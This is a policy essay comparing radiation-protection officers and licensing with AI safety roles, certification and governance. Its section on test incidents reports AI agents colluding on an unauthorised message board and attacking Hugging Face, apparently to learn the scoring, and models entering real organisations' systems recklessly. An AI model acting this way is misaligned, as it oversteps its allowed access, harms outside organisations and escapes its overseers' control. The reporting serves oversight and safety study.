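The hospital holds the licence, which names the officer. NRC's *Authorized Individuals* explains that candidates give their credentials to management, which submits them to the agency, so nobody can be approved as an officer without an employer. The hospital must get its licence amended before it changes officers. If the officer leaves, the hospital has 30 days to notify the NRC, and it can use a qualified temporary officer for up to 60 days a year.

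Management can still dismiss the officer, but the NRC will learn of the departure and must approve the successor. A hospital could replace a strict officer with a more compliant one, as long as the replacement is qualified.

Reactor operators, by contrast, hold licences as individuals. Part 55 of the regulations requires anyone who works a reactor's controls to have a licence from the NRC. According to the eCFR, an applicant must have carried out at least five significant control operations that affect the reactor's power or its chain reaction, though some can be done on a simulator. The employer must also certify the applicant's health.

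An operator who follows an unsafe instruction could lose their personal licence, which gives them a reason to refuse. But the licence offers little protection from the employer. According to the eCFR, it lasts six years but ends earlier if the operator leaves the company or the company decides that the operator no longer needs it.

Individual licences suit jobs in which one person at the controls can cause an accident and an examiner can test that person on a simulator of the same plant. Training or testing an AI model involves many engineers, and much of the work runs unattended, so an officer responsible for the whole programme seems a better fit. But American AI developers have no licence that would name the officer, so a developer can leave the post empty or fill it with an unqualified person without having to tell a regulator.

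### Advisers and supervisors in Europe

The European Union's 2013 directive on radiation safety divides the American officer's work between two posts, which one person can hold. A radiation protection expert, whose competence the national authorities recognise, advises the employer. A radiation protection officer supervises the safety arrangements on site and reports directly to the organisation's management.

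Britain makes the same division under different names. Its 2017 regulations require employers to consult a radiation protection adviser on matters such as plans for new installations. The adviser needs a certificate of competence from a body that the Health and Safety Executive recognises, and is often an outside consultant. A radiation protection supervisor, usually someone who already works in the department, makes sure that colleagues follow the local rules.

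Neither set of rules expressly gives these people the American officer's power to stop work. Some countries protect them in other ways. German law, for example, bars an employer from dismissing its radiation protection officer without serious cause while the officer holds the post and for a year afterward.

The European division of roles could suit AI testing. Few people can judge whether a test environment will contain a capable model, and one such expert could review the plans of several developers. Supervising a test needs less expertise, but someone has to be present while it runs.

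### When the post is empty

Wyoming Cardiopulmonary Services, a medical practice, had a licence that required a qualified officer. The officer named on it left, and the practice had no qualified, approved replacement until the NRC next amended the licence. In October 2024 the NRC cited the practice for a Severity Level III violation, the second-lowest of four levels. NRC's *2024 Materials Actions* mentions no injury or fine.

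The case was fairly typical. That year the NRC cited seven licence holders, including a county road commission and the Federal Highway Administration, for lacking the officer their licences required, and it lists no fine for any of them. Over the same period it proposed $9,000 penalties against several organisations that had lost radioactive sources or failed to secure them. A missing officer can add to a larger case. The NRC (2025) proposed a $14,400 penalty against Saint Francis Medical Center in Missouri for four violations, one of which concerned how the post was staffed.

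Some companies have an officer but bypass them. In 2011 Accurate NDE & Inspection, a Louisiana firm, settled a case that included a wilful failure to notify its officer when its licence required it, according to the NRC's *Escalated Enforcement Actions Issued to Materials Licensees*. The firm agreed to train its staff and pay $13,500.

These sums are small for most companies, so the officer's power probably depends more on the licence than on fines. The rule's main advantage is that leaving the post vacant is itself a violation, so the NRC can act without waiting for an injury or proving that an officer would have prevented one.

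The requirement may soon become looser. NRC's *Reducing Barriers to Medical Use Licensing* (2026), a proposal that closed for comment on 10 September, would let hospitals use a temporary officer for longer and would require fewer of them to have a safety committee. But officers would have more to check, because the NRC would stop reviewing the training of doctors who use radioactive material only for the most common diagnostic purposes, and hospitals would have to give their officers the authority to verify it instead. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) lists 31 March 2027 as the planned date for the final rule.

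### Safety officers at AI developers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer resembles a radiation safety officer more closely than most posts do. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as revised in 2026, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models, reviews major contracts, oversees the resources for carrying out the policy and receives reports of violations. The officer and the chief executive make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' systems pose similar risks anyway, the board and the trust must also approve.

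This gives the officer a share in the decision, not just an advisory role. But the policy's governance section doesn't specify what qualifications the officer needs, who appoints or removes the officer, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. A radiation safety officer can stop an unsafe operation without the hospital director's agreement.

An officer's seniority may matter more than the written rules. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, took the post in October 2024, according to AI Productivity, a website about AI tools. A chief executive would find it hard to ignore or dismiss a co-founder. But a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's progress, and a chief science officer who halts a training run delays their own research. Many hospital radiation safety officers also have a second job, but they rarely have an ownership stake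 in the hospital.

The officer can also no longer cite a rule requiring a pause. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, the original policy created the officer's post and included a promise to pause, which Anthropic dropped in February 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate. The officer can still withhold approval, but now has to persuade the chief executive that the risk justifies a pause.

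OpenAI gives its safety reviewers less formal power. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leadership on whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. Leadership makes the decision, and the board can reverse it.

### Posts that the law requires

Illinois passed a law in 2026 that covers the largest AI developers. Their duties on safety frameworks and outside audits begin on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm Latham & Watkins says the auditor must assess the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. That wording lets the developer decide who those people are and what power they have, whereas an Illinois hospital must name a qualified officer on its radiation licence. Still, an auditor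 could report that the person in charge of safety had no way to delay a release, which would be awkward for the developer.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to have a compliance function. *DSA Recital 99* describes it as independent of the platform's operations and staffed by officers with the necessary qualifications and experience. Its head reports directly to the management body and may warn it about risks or violations. Under Article 41, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the platform cannot remove the head of compliance without the management body's prior approval, so a product manager who resents a warning cannot dismiss the person who gave it. But the article gives the head no power to delay a new feature, and the management body that receives the warnings can also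 approve the head's dismissal.

| Post | Who appoints? | Who can dismiss? | Can the person halt work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American radiation safety officer | Management, subject to the regulator's approval | Management, but the successor needs approval too | Yes, if the work is unsafe |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Anthropic, under no published procedure in its policy | Anthropic, likewise | By withholding approval of development or release, a decision shared with the chief executive |
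| Senior personnel under the Illinois law | The developer | The developer | The developer decides, and an auditor reviews it from 2028 |
| Head of compliance at a large EU platform | The platform | The platform, with its management body's approval | No, but may warn the management body |

None of the three newer roles clearly covers testing, which is where the harm came from in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's officer approves development and deployment, and the platform rules concern services that people already use.

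### Models that left the test

When developers test a model's hacking ability on practice targets, they normally switch off the safeguards that block hacking so they can measure the model's full ability. In 2026, models from several developers reached real organisations' systems during such tests.

In OpenAI's case, agents coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI allowed two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to investigate on its premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed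 to be learning how the test was scored.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its test transcripts, and it added a fourth in September. It had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. CNN and *The Indian Express* reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

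According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, again without the usual safeguards, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### What an officer would have had to approve

Radiation rules suggest what a qualified officer might have reviewed before these tests:

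- **The barrier.** Somebody had recently tried to reach the outside world from inside the test environment, in the configuration that the model would use, and had failed.
- **The missing safeguards.** The test needed a model without its usual filters, and other protections took their place.
- **The contractor's part.** The developer and the supplier of the test environment had agreed in writing who was responsible for isolating it.
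- **The watch.** Somebody on duty would receive an alarm if the model left the environment, and could end the test immediately.

All four have some precedent. In 2024 the NRC cited Ionetix Alpha Corporation for not making sure that safety interlocks and monitoring were in place before it ran its cyclotron, a machine that makes radioactive material. Interlocks shut a machine down when a protective condition fails, and Ionetix's licence required them before operation. Companies that bring radioactive material to a client's premises must get a letter from the client setting out each side's authority and responsibility. Anthropic's first three incidents involved an environment supplied by another company, so such a letter would at least have established who was responsible for checking the connection.

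An officer who insisted on the first check would probably have caught Anthropic's configuration error. Such an officer might not have prevented the OpenAI incident, because the models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, and an inspector may miss a way out that a capable model later finds. The power to stop a running test would have mattered more, since the attack lasted for days. At the British institute, internet access was part of the plan, so checking the barriers would not have revealed a fault. An officer would have had to judge whether the test was worth the risk of allowing live access with safeguards missing. That decision requires both expertise and the authority to refuse.

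Watching the tests is also harder than watching a radiation monitor. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, covered 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A person reading one transcript a minute would need 2,350 hours to read that many, more than a year of full-time work. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases. Any officer would have to rely on automated alarms, and a large part of the job would be checking how often those alarms miss something.

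### What the investigators said was missing

In its accounts, Anthropic identifies the missing barrier and the models' poor judgement. METR was more concerned about what outsiders could learn afterwards. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR called for independent investigations to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or colluded. It also wanted investigators to trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's remedies would address them. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower investigations first to give the public the basic facts sooner.

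The six days at OpenAI were closer to the narrow kind. Anthropic later agreed to give METR eight weeks, with access to additional transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. Both developers agreed to let the investigators in, whereas a radiation licence holder has to admit the NRC's inspectors.

METR would have found answers to some of its simpler questions in an officer's paperwork. A signed approval for each test would have recorded the model, the safeguards it lacked, the state of the barrier and the person on duty. METR could not have learned from these records why the models behaved as they did.

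## What AI safety workers could be certified in

A law that requires a qualified officer or auditor needs a way to decide who is qualified. An examination can do this, but someone first has to study what the job involves, and nobody has yet done that for AI safety work on the scale an examination needs. Most AI credentials on sale in 2026 cover governance, auditing or security management, not the practical work of attacking a model or measuring what it can do.

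### How a certification is built

Certifying bodies usually start by surveying people who already do the job, as the health physicists' board eventually did. They ask how often practitioners do each task and how much harm a mistake would cause. They use the answers to list the job's tasks, the knowledge each task requires, and the share of exam questions each subject should get.

Practitioners then write the questions, and the body tries them out on real candidates without counting the answers. If 80% of the strongest candidates get a trial question right but only 30% of the weakest do, the question separates the two groups and the body keeps it. If 40% of the strongest and 60% of the weakest get it right, the wording is probably ambiguous or the official answer is wrong. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional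 (AIGP) certification. Its exam has 85 scored questions and 15 unscored ones, according to the *AIGP Candidate Handbook*. Unscored questions normally serve as this kind of trial.

A common way to set the pass mark is the Angoff method, in which a panel of experts estimates the chance that a candidate who is only just competent would answer each question correctly. If three experts estimate 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the question adds their average, 0.7, to the pass mark. If the averages for all 85 questions add up to 58, candidates need 58 correct answers. A harder set of questions produces a lower pass mark, so nobody fails just for sitting a harder version. An examination board sets IAPP's pass mark with the help of statistical analysis, and IAPP then converts that mark to 300 on a scale from 100 to 500.

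The body also needs a way to revoke certificates. Renewal removes people who don't keep their knowledge current, and a code of conduct gives the body grounds for removing people who behave badly. To enforce the code, the body has to accept complaints, investigate them, hear the holder's side and allow an appeal. This is expensive, and a body funded by fees has little reason to look for holders to expel.

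### What practitioners agree on

The closest thing to a survey of AI safety practitioners is *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint study by the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Between November 2024 and February 2025, the researchers held 15 interviews with auditors, evaluators, standards specialists and providers of training or certification. They asked about "AI assurance", a mainly British term for measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy and communicating the result. It covers auditing, red-teaming and much of evaluation.

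The interviewees agreed on the purpose of the work and on three areas of knowledge: technical skill, law and policy, and risk management. They disagreed about what this meant in practice. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve the word "audit" for a precisely defined exercise, while others used it as shorthand with clients. One said the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

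Hardly anyone has deep knowledge of all three areas, so the interviewees preferred teams of specialists to generalists. Groves and colleagues therefore recommend certification in separate tracks, such as technical testing, risk management and legal assessment, with further credentials for fields such as healthcare or finance. Health physicists chose a single certificate in the basics. An AI scheme could combine the two approaches, with a common first exam and then a track for each kind of work, but its designers would still have to decide what the first exam covers.

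Nearly every interviewee thought that some kind of certification would help, but they disagreed on who should run it, and many suggested their own organisation. One interviewee said that plenty of people already doing the work had the expertise and did not need another certificate. Groves and colleagues warn that if such people do not get certified, the certificate could come to suggest that its holder is new to the work. Health physicists avoided this by certifying their best-known colleagues without an examination.

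Fifteen interviews can show which disagreements exist but not how common each view is. The sample also included the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI, which train and certify AI auditors and would benefit from a growing market for certificates. Groves and colleagues acknowledge that the interviewees' incentives may have been misaligned. An examination board would need a much larger survey, with questions about what people do each week.

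### Red-teamers

Penetration testers, who break into a client's computers with permission and report how they did it, already take practical examinations. The best known is for the Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) certification, from the American training company OffSec. Candidates have 23 hours and 45 minutes to break into six machines while a supervisor watches by webcam, then another 24 hours to write a report. Three standalone machines are worth 20 points each, and the other three form a small corporate network worth 40. The pass mark is 70 out of 100.

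CREST, a British nonprofit, certifies testers at several levels and accredits the firms that employ them. Its certificates last three years, and holders must take an exam again to renew them. This is stricter than collecting credits at conferences, and it suits a field in which old techniques stop working.

An AI version could give each candidate a chatbot with access to email and customer records, a set of rules for it to follow, and several planted weaknesses. The candidate would have a day to find the weaknesses and another to write them up. Scoring would be harder than for the OSCP, because the same attack on an AI system may work on one attempt and fail on the next. An attack that succeeds three times in ten has exposed a real weakness, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. So the examiner would have to give marks for recording every attempt and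 reporting the uncertainty, as well as for successful attacks.

Practical examinations are also expensive to replace once their contents leak. In August 2020, folders of notes on CREST's examinations appeared on GitHub, a website for sharing code. They seemed to come from NCC Group, a large British testing company, and prompted allegations that candidates had been able to rehearse the tasks. NCC Group said the folders contained some of its internal training material, and CREST investigated. A testing company that sends many candidates to the same examination can also learn its contents by asking each one what came up. An AI examination would leak more easily in this way if most of its candidates came from a few developers, so the examiners would need a large stock of planted weaknesses and would have to retire them often.

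OffSec bans AI chatbots during the OSCP, its penetration-testing exam. A red-teaming exam could hardly do the same, because red-teamers use models to write and vary their attacks. But if every candidate has the same assistant, it may produce most of the attacks. Examiners could therefore interview candidates afterwards about why an attack worked and what they would try if the developer blocked it. Interviews cost more than automatic marking, and some examiners may be stricter than others.

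Examiners have to know about a weakness before they can plant it, so the certificate should name safeguard testing, not red-teaming as a whole.

### Evaluators and auditors

Evaluators need to know experimental design, statistics and the subject being tested. The first two are relatively easy to examine, because the principles are old and many questions have a correct answer. An examiner could give candidates a flawed report and ask them what is wrong with it. For example, the model might have been exposed to the answer key, or the report might compare two models with different computing budgets.

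Another question might be about a second model that scores the first one's answers. Suppose the scoring model flags 40 of 1,000 answers as harmful. Human experts check all 40 and agree that 30 are harmful. They also check 200 of the 960 unflagged answers and find that 5 are harmful.

1. In that sample, 5 / 200 = 2.5% of the answers that the scoring model passed were harmful.
2. Applied to all 960, this suggests about 24 missed harmful answers.
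3. The estimated total is 30 + 24 = 54, so about 5.4% of the answers were harmful, not 4%.

A good candidate would add that the estimate of 24 is based on only five cases and could easily be wrong by half. They should also say what they would do next, such as checking more of the unflagged answers before the developer relies on the result.

Subject knowledge is a bigger obstacle. A virology test needs someone who understands virology, and a general certificate in evaluation would not show that its holder does. Worse, according to Groves and colleagues, a holder might take the certificate as proof of competence in a field they do not know, and pass a system that is unsafe there. The scheme could offer a track for each subject, but some tracks might have only a few dozen candidates in the world. It would probably be better to certify evaluators in method and have them record which outside experts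 reviewed the tasks.

The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes research with the Alan Turing Institute on the skills that AI auditors need. It found that all auditors need to understand risks, regulation and the sector in which a system operates. Those who audit a company's management also need skills such as leadership, while those who test systems need more technical expertise. Firms mostly trained auditors themselves because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. This makes it hard for clients to judge an auditor's competence, since each firm vouches for its own training.

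### Trust-and-safety staff

Trust-and-safety staff need to know policy, law and languages. Examiners could test policy by giving candidates an invented set of rules and asking them to decide a batch of cases and explain their decisions. The exam should not test one company's rules, because these change often and differ from those of its competitors.

Examiners should count missed violations and wrongful removals separately. If 20 out of 200 posts break the rules, a candidate who approves every post is right 90% of the time but catches no violations. Examiners also need experienced moderators to decide the cases first. They should drop any case on which those moderators cannot agree, or use it only to test how well a candidate explains a decision.

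Some laws apply to many employers. American providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, and the European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users reasons when they remove content. A certificate would have to state which country's law the holder knows and in which languages they can judge a threat, a joke or a slur. Companies' language coverage is very uneven. In its first report under the European law, in late 2023, the social network X listed 2,294 moderators working in English and 81 in German.

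The Trust & Safety Professional Association, which practitioners founded in 2020, publishes a curriculum that could be a starting point. But many moderators work for outsourcing firms at low wages. An examination that costs several hundred dollars would mostly certify people who write policy in head offices, unless employers paid for moderators to take it.

### Disturbing material as an occupational hazard

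Among AI safety workers, trust-and-safety staff also face the health risk most like the one radiation protection addresses. In a 2024 study, Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University surveyed 213 content moderators and found that more than a quarter had moderate to severe psychological distress. Distress and secondary trauma (symptoms from seeing other people's suffering) rose with how often the moderators saw distressing content, which the researchers called a dose-response relationship. Supportive colleagues seemed to weaken that relationship.

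A survey at one moment cannot prove that the content caused the distress, and it may understate the harm if the people worst affected have already left. Evidence from lawsuits tends to overstate the harm, because people who sue are more likely to be ill than their colleagues. *The Guardian* reported in December 2024 that doctors had assessed 144 people who had moderated Facebook content in Kenya and were suing over their working conditions, and had found severe or extremely severe symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder in 81% of them. That figure does not apply to moderators in general.

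AI development creates the same exposure. In 2023 *Time* reported on workers in Kenya who had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence so that OpenAI could train a filter. Three of them said they had to read between 150 and 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, said the figure was 70. In a radiation workplace, an accredited laboratory's dose records would have settled such a dispute.

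Employers could keep a comparable record, because moderation software already logs what each person opens and for how long. Hours worked are a poor substitute for this record. Suppose two moderators each review 400 items in a shift and spend 20 seconds on each disturbing one. If 8% of the first moderator's items are disturbing, that person sees about 11 minutes of such material. If the second works on child abuse reports and 90% are disturbing, that person sees two hours of it.

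Minutes alone can't serve as a dose, because a minute of video with screaming probably does more harm than a minute of text. Health physicists would handle this by weighting each type. Nobody has data good enough to set those weights, and people vary widely in what affects them and how badly. But employers could record minutes by category now, and researchers could work out the weights later, much as they used early radiation badge records to study cancer.

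Several measures already reduce exposure as shielding does. Software recognises known abuse images by a digital fingerprint, so nobody has to review the same picture again. Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease (2020) tested a tool that blurs an image and lets the reviewer uncover parts of it. It reduced exposure without making reviewers slower or less accurate. In a 2020 settlement with American moderators, Facebook agreed to provide tools that mute videos and show them in black and white. These measures come close to meeting the ALARA duty, since they lower exposure with few drawbacks.

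Maximum limits on exposure to traumatic content are rarer. In 2025 an international alliance of moderators' unions called for daily limits and an end to unrealistic quotas. Such a limit would require someone with the authority to move a person to other work, and a record that followed moderators between contractors. Employers have a reason not to keep that record, because a former employee could use it in court. Red-teamers who test for the same kinds of content would need the same protection.

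### The credentials on sale in 2026

The *Candidate Handbook Artificial Intelligence Manager* (2026), from the training and certification company PECB, uses the word "certified" only for programmes under ISO/IEC 17024. The same distinction helps to sort the better-known AI credentials, although their sellers do not always use the word so strictly.

| Credential | Kind | Who may enter? | Examination | How can a holder lose it? |
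| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIGP (IAPP) | Certification | Anyone | 100 questions, supervised | By not earning 20 study credits in two years |
| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | Certification | Holders of certain audit or accountancy credentials | 90 questions in 2.5 hours | By losing the underlying credential, missing the yearly study requirement or breaching the code of ethics |
| AI security certification (ISC2) | Planned certification | Probably people with some cybersecurity experience | Trials due in early 2027 | Rules not yet announced |
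| Trusted AI Safety Expert (Cloud Security Alliance) | Training certificate | Anyone who buys the course | 60 questions, open-book and unsupervised | No procedure in the launch announcement |
| CertifAIEd Professional (IEEE) | Certification with a compulsory course | People with a year's experience of using AI at work | Taken after the course | By not renewing after three years |

Anyone who pays the fee and passes the exam can earn the AIGP. Training Camp, which sells preparation courses, lists the fee in *IAPP AIGP Certification* as $649 for members and $799 for others. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) includes a sample question that asks which three of five measures to track in a deployed model. This tests useful knowledge, but a candidate could answer it without ever having monitored a deployed model. According to IAPP's *Candidate Handbook*, the American accreditation board has accredited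 some of IAPP's privacy certifications but not the AIGP. Accreditation matters partly because it forces a certifying body to separate its teachers from its examiners. Instructors on IAPP's accredited programmes cannot see the tests, according to its *Certification FAQs*.

ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, has the strictest entry rule. Candidates must already hold its own auditing certification or an equivalent, and ISACA's *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* extended the list to qualifications such as that of Britain's chartered certified accountants. The AI certification also requires ten hours of AI study a year and adherence to a code of ethics, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. Holders renew it every three years through further study rather than another examination, according to O*NET OnLine's *Certification*. Because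 ISACA added AI to an existing profession, it already had experience requirements and a disciplinary system. However, an excellent evaluator with a doctorate in statistics cannot enter without first qualifying as an auditor.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and Northeastern University sell the Trusted AI Safety Expert credential for $795, including the course. Theimer (2025) calls it both a certificate and a certification programme in the launch announcement, *Introducing TAISE*, but it is a training certificate. The exam has six questions on each of the ten course modules, so its weighting seems to follow the course rather than a survey of the job. The pass mark is 80%, or 48 out of 60. Someone who gets 75% of such questions right on average has about a 23% chance of passing on one attempt, and about 40% over the two attempts included in the price. These odds matter little,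 because the exam is unsupervised and candidates can put the questions to a chatbot.

IEEE, an engineers' association, checks that applicants have used AI at work for a year, but doesn't require experience in assessing it. The syllabus covers accountability, transparency, privacy and bias. Non-members pay $1,448 for the self-study course and examination. IEEE lists certificate holders in a public registry, so clients can check claims to be certified. The registry has fewer than 200 names, and being listed has no legal force.

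ISC2, which runs one of the best-known cybersecurity certifications, decided that AI security had become distinct enough to need a separate one. According to Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills*, it is recruiting volunteers to define the knowledge and write the questions, and has given itself five months to settle the scope and audience. This is closer to the method a sound certification needs, although recruiting self-selected volunteers is not the same as conducting a survey.

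The AIGP is somewhat useful to an employer hiring someone to set up a governance programme, and ISACA's credential is more useful to one hiring an auditor. Neither credential shows that a person can find a flaw in a frontier model or design a trustworthy test of such a model. For those jobs, an employer would do better to ask for a portfolio or set a trial task.

### Britain's plan for a profession

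Britain has gone furthest towards deliberately building a profession. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT estimated that the country's AI assurance sector employed about 12,500 people. It also found that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of the existing certifications, so clients had no easy way to tell a good provider from a bad one.

The department considered certifying or registering individuals, certifying the processes that firms use, such as a particular kind of bias audit, and accrediting the firms themselves. It chose the first as the best option for the near term.

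DSIT rejected certifying processes and accrediting firms for now, for practical reasons. Firms combine methods differently for each client, so a certificate for one method would cover only part of the job. Certifying a process can also be slow and expensive. Under an international scheme for security products, approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. DSIT also worried that certifying a process might imply a consensus that does not exist. Accrediting firms requires technical standards to judge them against, and few exist.

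That last worry also applies to certifying people, since examiners cannot mark an answer unless they agree on what makes a good one. But examiners can ask a candidate to compare two disputed methods and defend a choice, whereas a body that certifies processes has to approve one of them. The stronger objection to DSIT's choice is that a certified auditor may still work for a firm that allows too little time, or audit a client that withholds its data. Neither kind of check can replace the other, so radiation protection certifies people and also accredits laboratories.

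DSIT thought it premature to create a regulated body at once. Instead it promised a consortium to do the preparatory work, with AI auditing as a likely first specialism because the auditing market was relatively mature. The consortium started nine months later, in June 2026, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its initial term is one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. The other founding members are UKAS, the National Physical Laboratory, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Chartered Quality Institute, two independent experts and the national standards body. No AI developer is a founding member, though companies can take part through an advisory group run by techUK, the industry's trade association.

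BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* sets out what the consortium should deliver in its first year:

- a framework of the skills and knowledge that practitioners need
- a voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration
- a list of the information that different kinds of assurance require from a client
- recommendations on data standards and on matching other countries' rules
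- recommendations for the profession's growth, including whether to certify or only register people, and whether to include companies' own staff

The last item matters most for red-teamers and evaluators, because many of them work inside AI developers and would be left out of a profession limited to outside auditors. Removing someone from the register for breaking a voluntary code would hurt them only if clients checked the register before hiring. Two of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed wanted regulators to handle enforcement.

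By late September 2026 the consortium had certified nobody. It was working on the code, the skills framework and the list of information needs, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). At a meeting on 28 September, techUK planned to test the draft framework against practitioners' experience and discuss a route to certification, starting with auditors. The government's £11 million fund for new assurance methods also seemed to be behind schedule. DSIT had planned to open it in the spring, but techUK still listed the fund's priorities as a matter for discussion.

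BCS has campaigned for professional registration in AI. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports a speech in Edinburgh by BCS's deputy president, Emma Logan, who compared AI work with medicine and cited the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Logan said that four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. In an earlier BCS poll, reported in the Engineering Council's *Industry news*, 82% thought that IT professionals in high-impact AI roles should be on a professional register. BCS already registers IT professionals and would be an obvious candidate to run the new register, so it has something to gain. Such polls also show only that people like the idea of registration. They don't show whether people would pay for it or whether it would prevent the next incident.

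### How long the knowledge lasts

The most serious objection to all these schemes is that the subject changes faster than an examination can. The health physicists' board took three years to study its members' work. Over a similar period, AI evaluators went from scoring chatbots' answers to investigating hundreds of agents that had attacked a company together. Groves and colleagues raise the same problem and add that a certificate tied to a particular law loses its value if the law changes. One interviewee wanted something general enough to survive progress in the field but precise enough to be meaningful.

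Some of the knowledge does last, however, and examiners can separate it from the rest.

| Group | Likely to last for years | Likely to date within months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red-teamers | Agreeing on scope, recording every attempt, reporting a flaw without spreading it | Particular attacks and tools |
| Evaluators | Sampling, fair comparisons, estimating error | Particular benchmarks, scaffolds and scoring models |
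| AI auditors | Weighing evidence, checking records, refusing a conflict of interest | Particular laws and technical standards |
| Trust-and-safety staff | Applying a rule consistently, explaining a decision, knowing when to ask for help | Platform rules, slang and current scams |

A certifying body could test candidates once on the material in the first column and give them short, frequent tests on the material in the second. ISACA's requirement of ten hours a year is a mild version of this. A body that certifies red-teamers might copy CREST and require a new practical exam every three years, or more often if the weaknesses planted in the exam became too easy.

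The subjects that stay relevant are less specific to AI safety. A good statistician already understands sampling, and a good financial auditor already knows how to weigh evidence. An exam on only these subjects might certify people who have never worked with a modern AI system. Ethics and judgement are also the hardest subjects to test on paper, because candidates know which answer the examiner wants. Supervised work and references from colleagues give better evidence, but newcomers then depend on the same few employers to enter the field.

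Automation could also soon make a certificate in running tests obsolete. AI systems already write attacks, run tests, score answers and read transcripts, and Groves and colleagues cite a report that Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of its risk assessments. If this continues, certification might have to concentrate on deciding what to test, checking the AI's work and taking responsibility for the conclusion. People are still needed for these tasks. For example, Anthropic's first automated search for incidents missed one, and people had to decide how much further to look.

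AI systems may eventually find more errors in test reports than certified evaluators do. A human signature would then add accountability but little accuracy. Groves and colleagues ask whether the AI systems that score other models should themselves need certification, and who would certify them. Examiners could test human evaluators and scoring models on the same set of transcripts with known errors to find out which needs the other's supervision.

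## Whether certification and licensing make work safer

An examination for AI safety workers is worth its cost only if it leads those who pass to do safer work or helps clients choose better people. Economists have looked for both effects in other occupations, mostly by comparing American states with different licensing laws. They have found a clear benefit in one early case and very little benefit in most of the recent ones.

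### What a credential does to a market

Buyers often can't judge a professional's work, even after paying for it. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this can drive good sellers out of a market. Suppose half of AI auditors are careful and half are careless. A careful audit costs $100,000 to carry out and is worth $130,000 to a client. A careless one costs $40,000 and is worth $50,000. Clients who can't tell the auditors apart will pay at most the average value, $90,000. Careful auditors lose money at that price and leave. Once clients realise that only careless auditors remain, they will pay at most $50,000.

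A trustworthy certificate can bring careful auditors back into the market. If earning it adds $10,000 to the cost of each audit, they can still make a profit at any price between $110,000 and $130,000. Clients with simpler needs can keep buying cheap audits.

A licence conveys less information than a certificate, because it shows only that an auditor has met the same minimum as everyone else working legally. Licensing also removes the cheaper audits and forces out anyone who can't meet the standard, so the remaining auditors can charge more. Some clients will then go without an audit or attempt their own. In the worst case, this harm outweighs the gain from better auditors.

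The argument for a licence is stronger when bad work harms people other than the client. *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) gives the example of construction, where passers-by bear some of the risk and the client may therefore pay too little for safety. AI auditing has the same problem. A developer that mainly wants quick approval may prefer a careless auditor, and a voluntary certificate does not stop it from hiring one.

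### Wages and the supply of workers

Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated the costs of licensing from a large federal survey of workers, which has asked about licences since 2015. They used the fact that states license different occupations, often for no obvious reason. Minnesota, for example, licenses dental assistants and Wisconsin doesn't. For each occupation in each state, they compared the share of workers with a licence with the share expected from that occupation nationally and from the state's other occupations. They then checked whether wages and employment also differed where the licensed share was higher or lower than expected.

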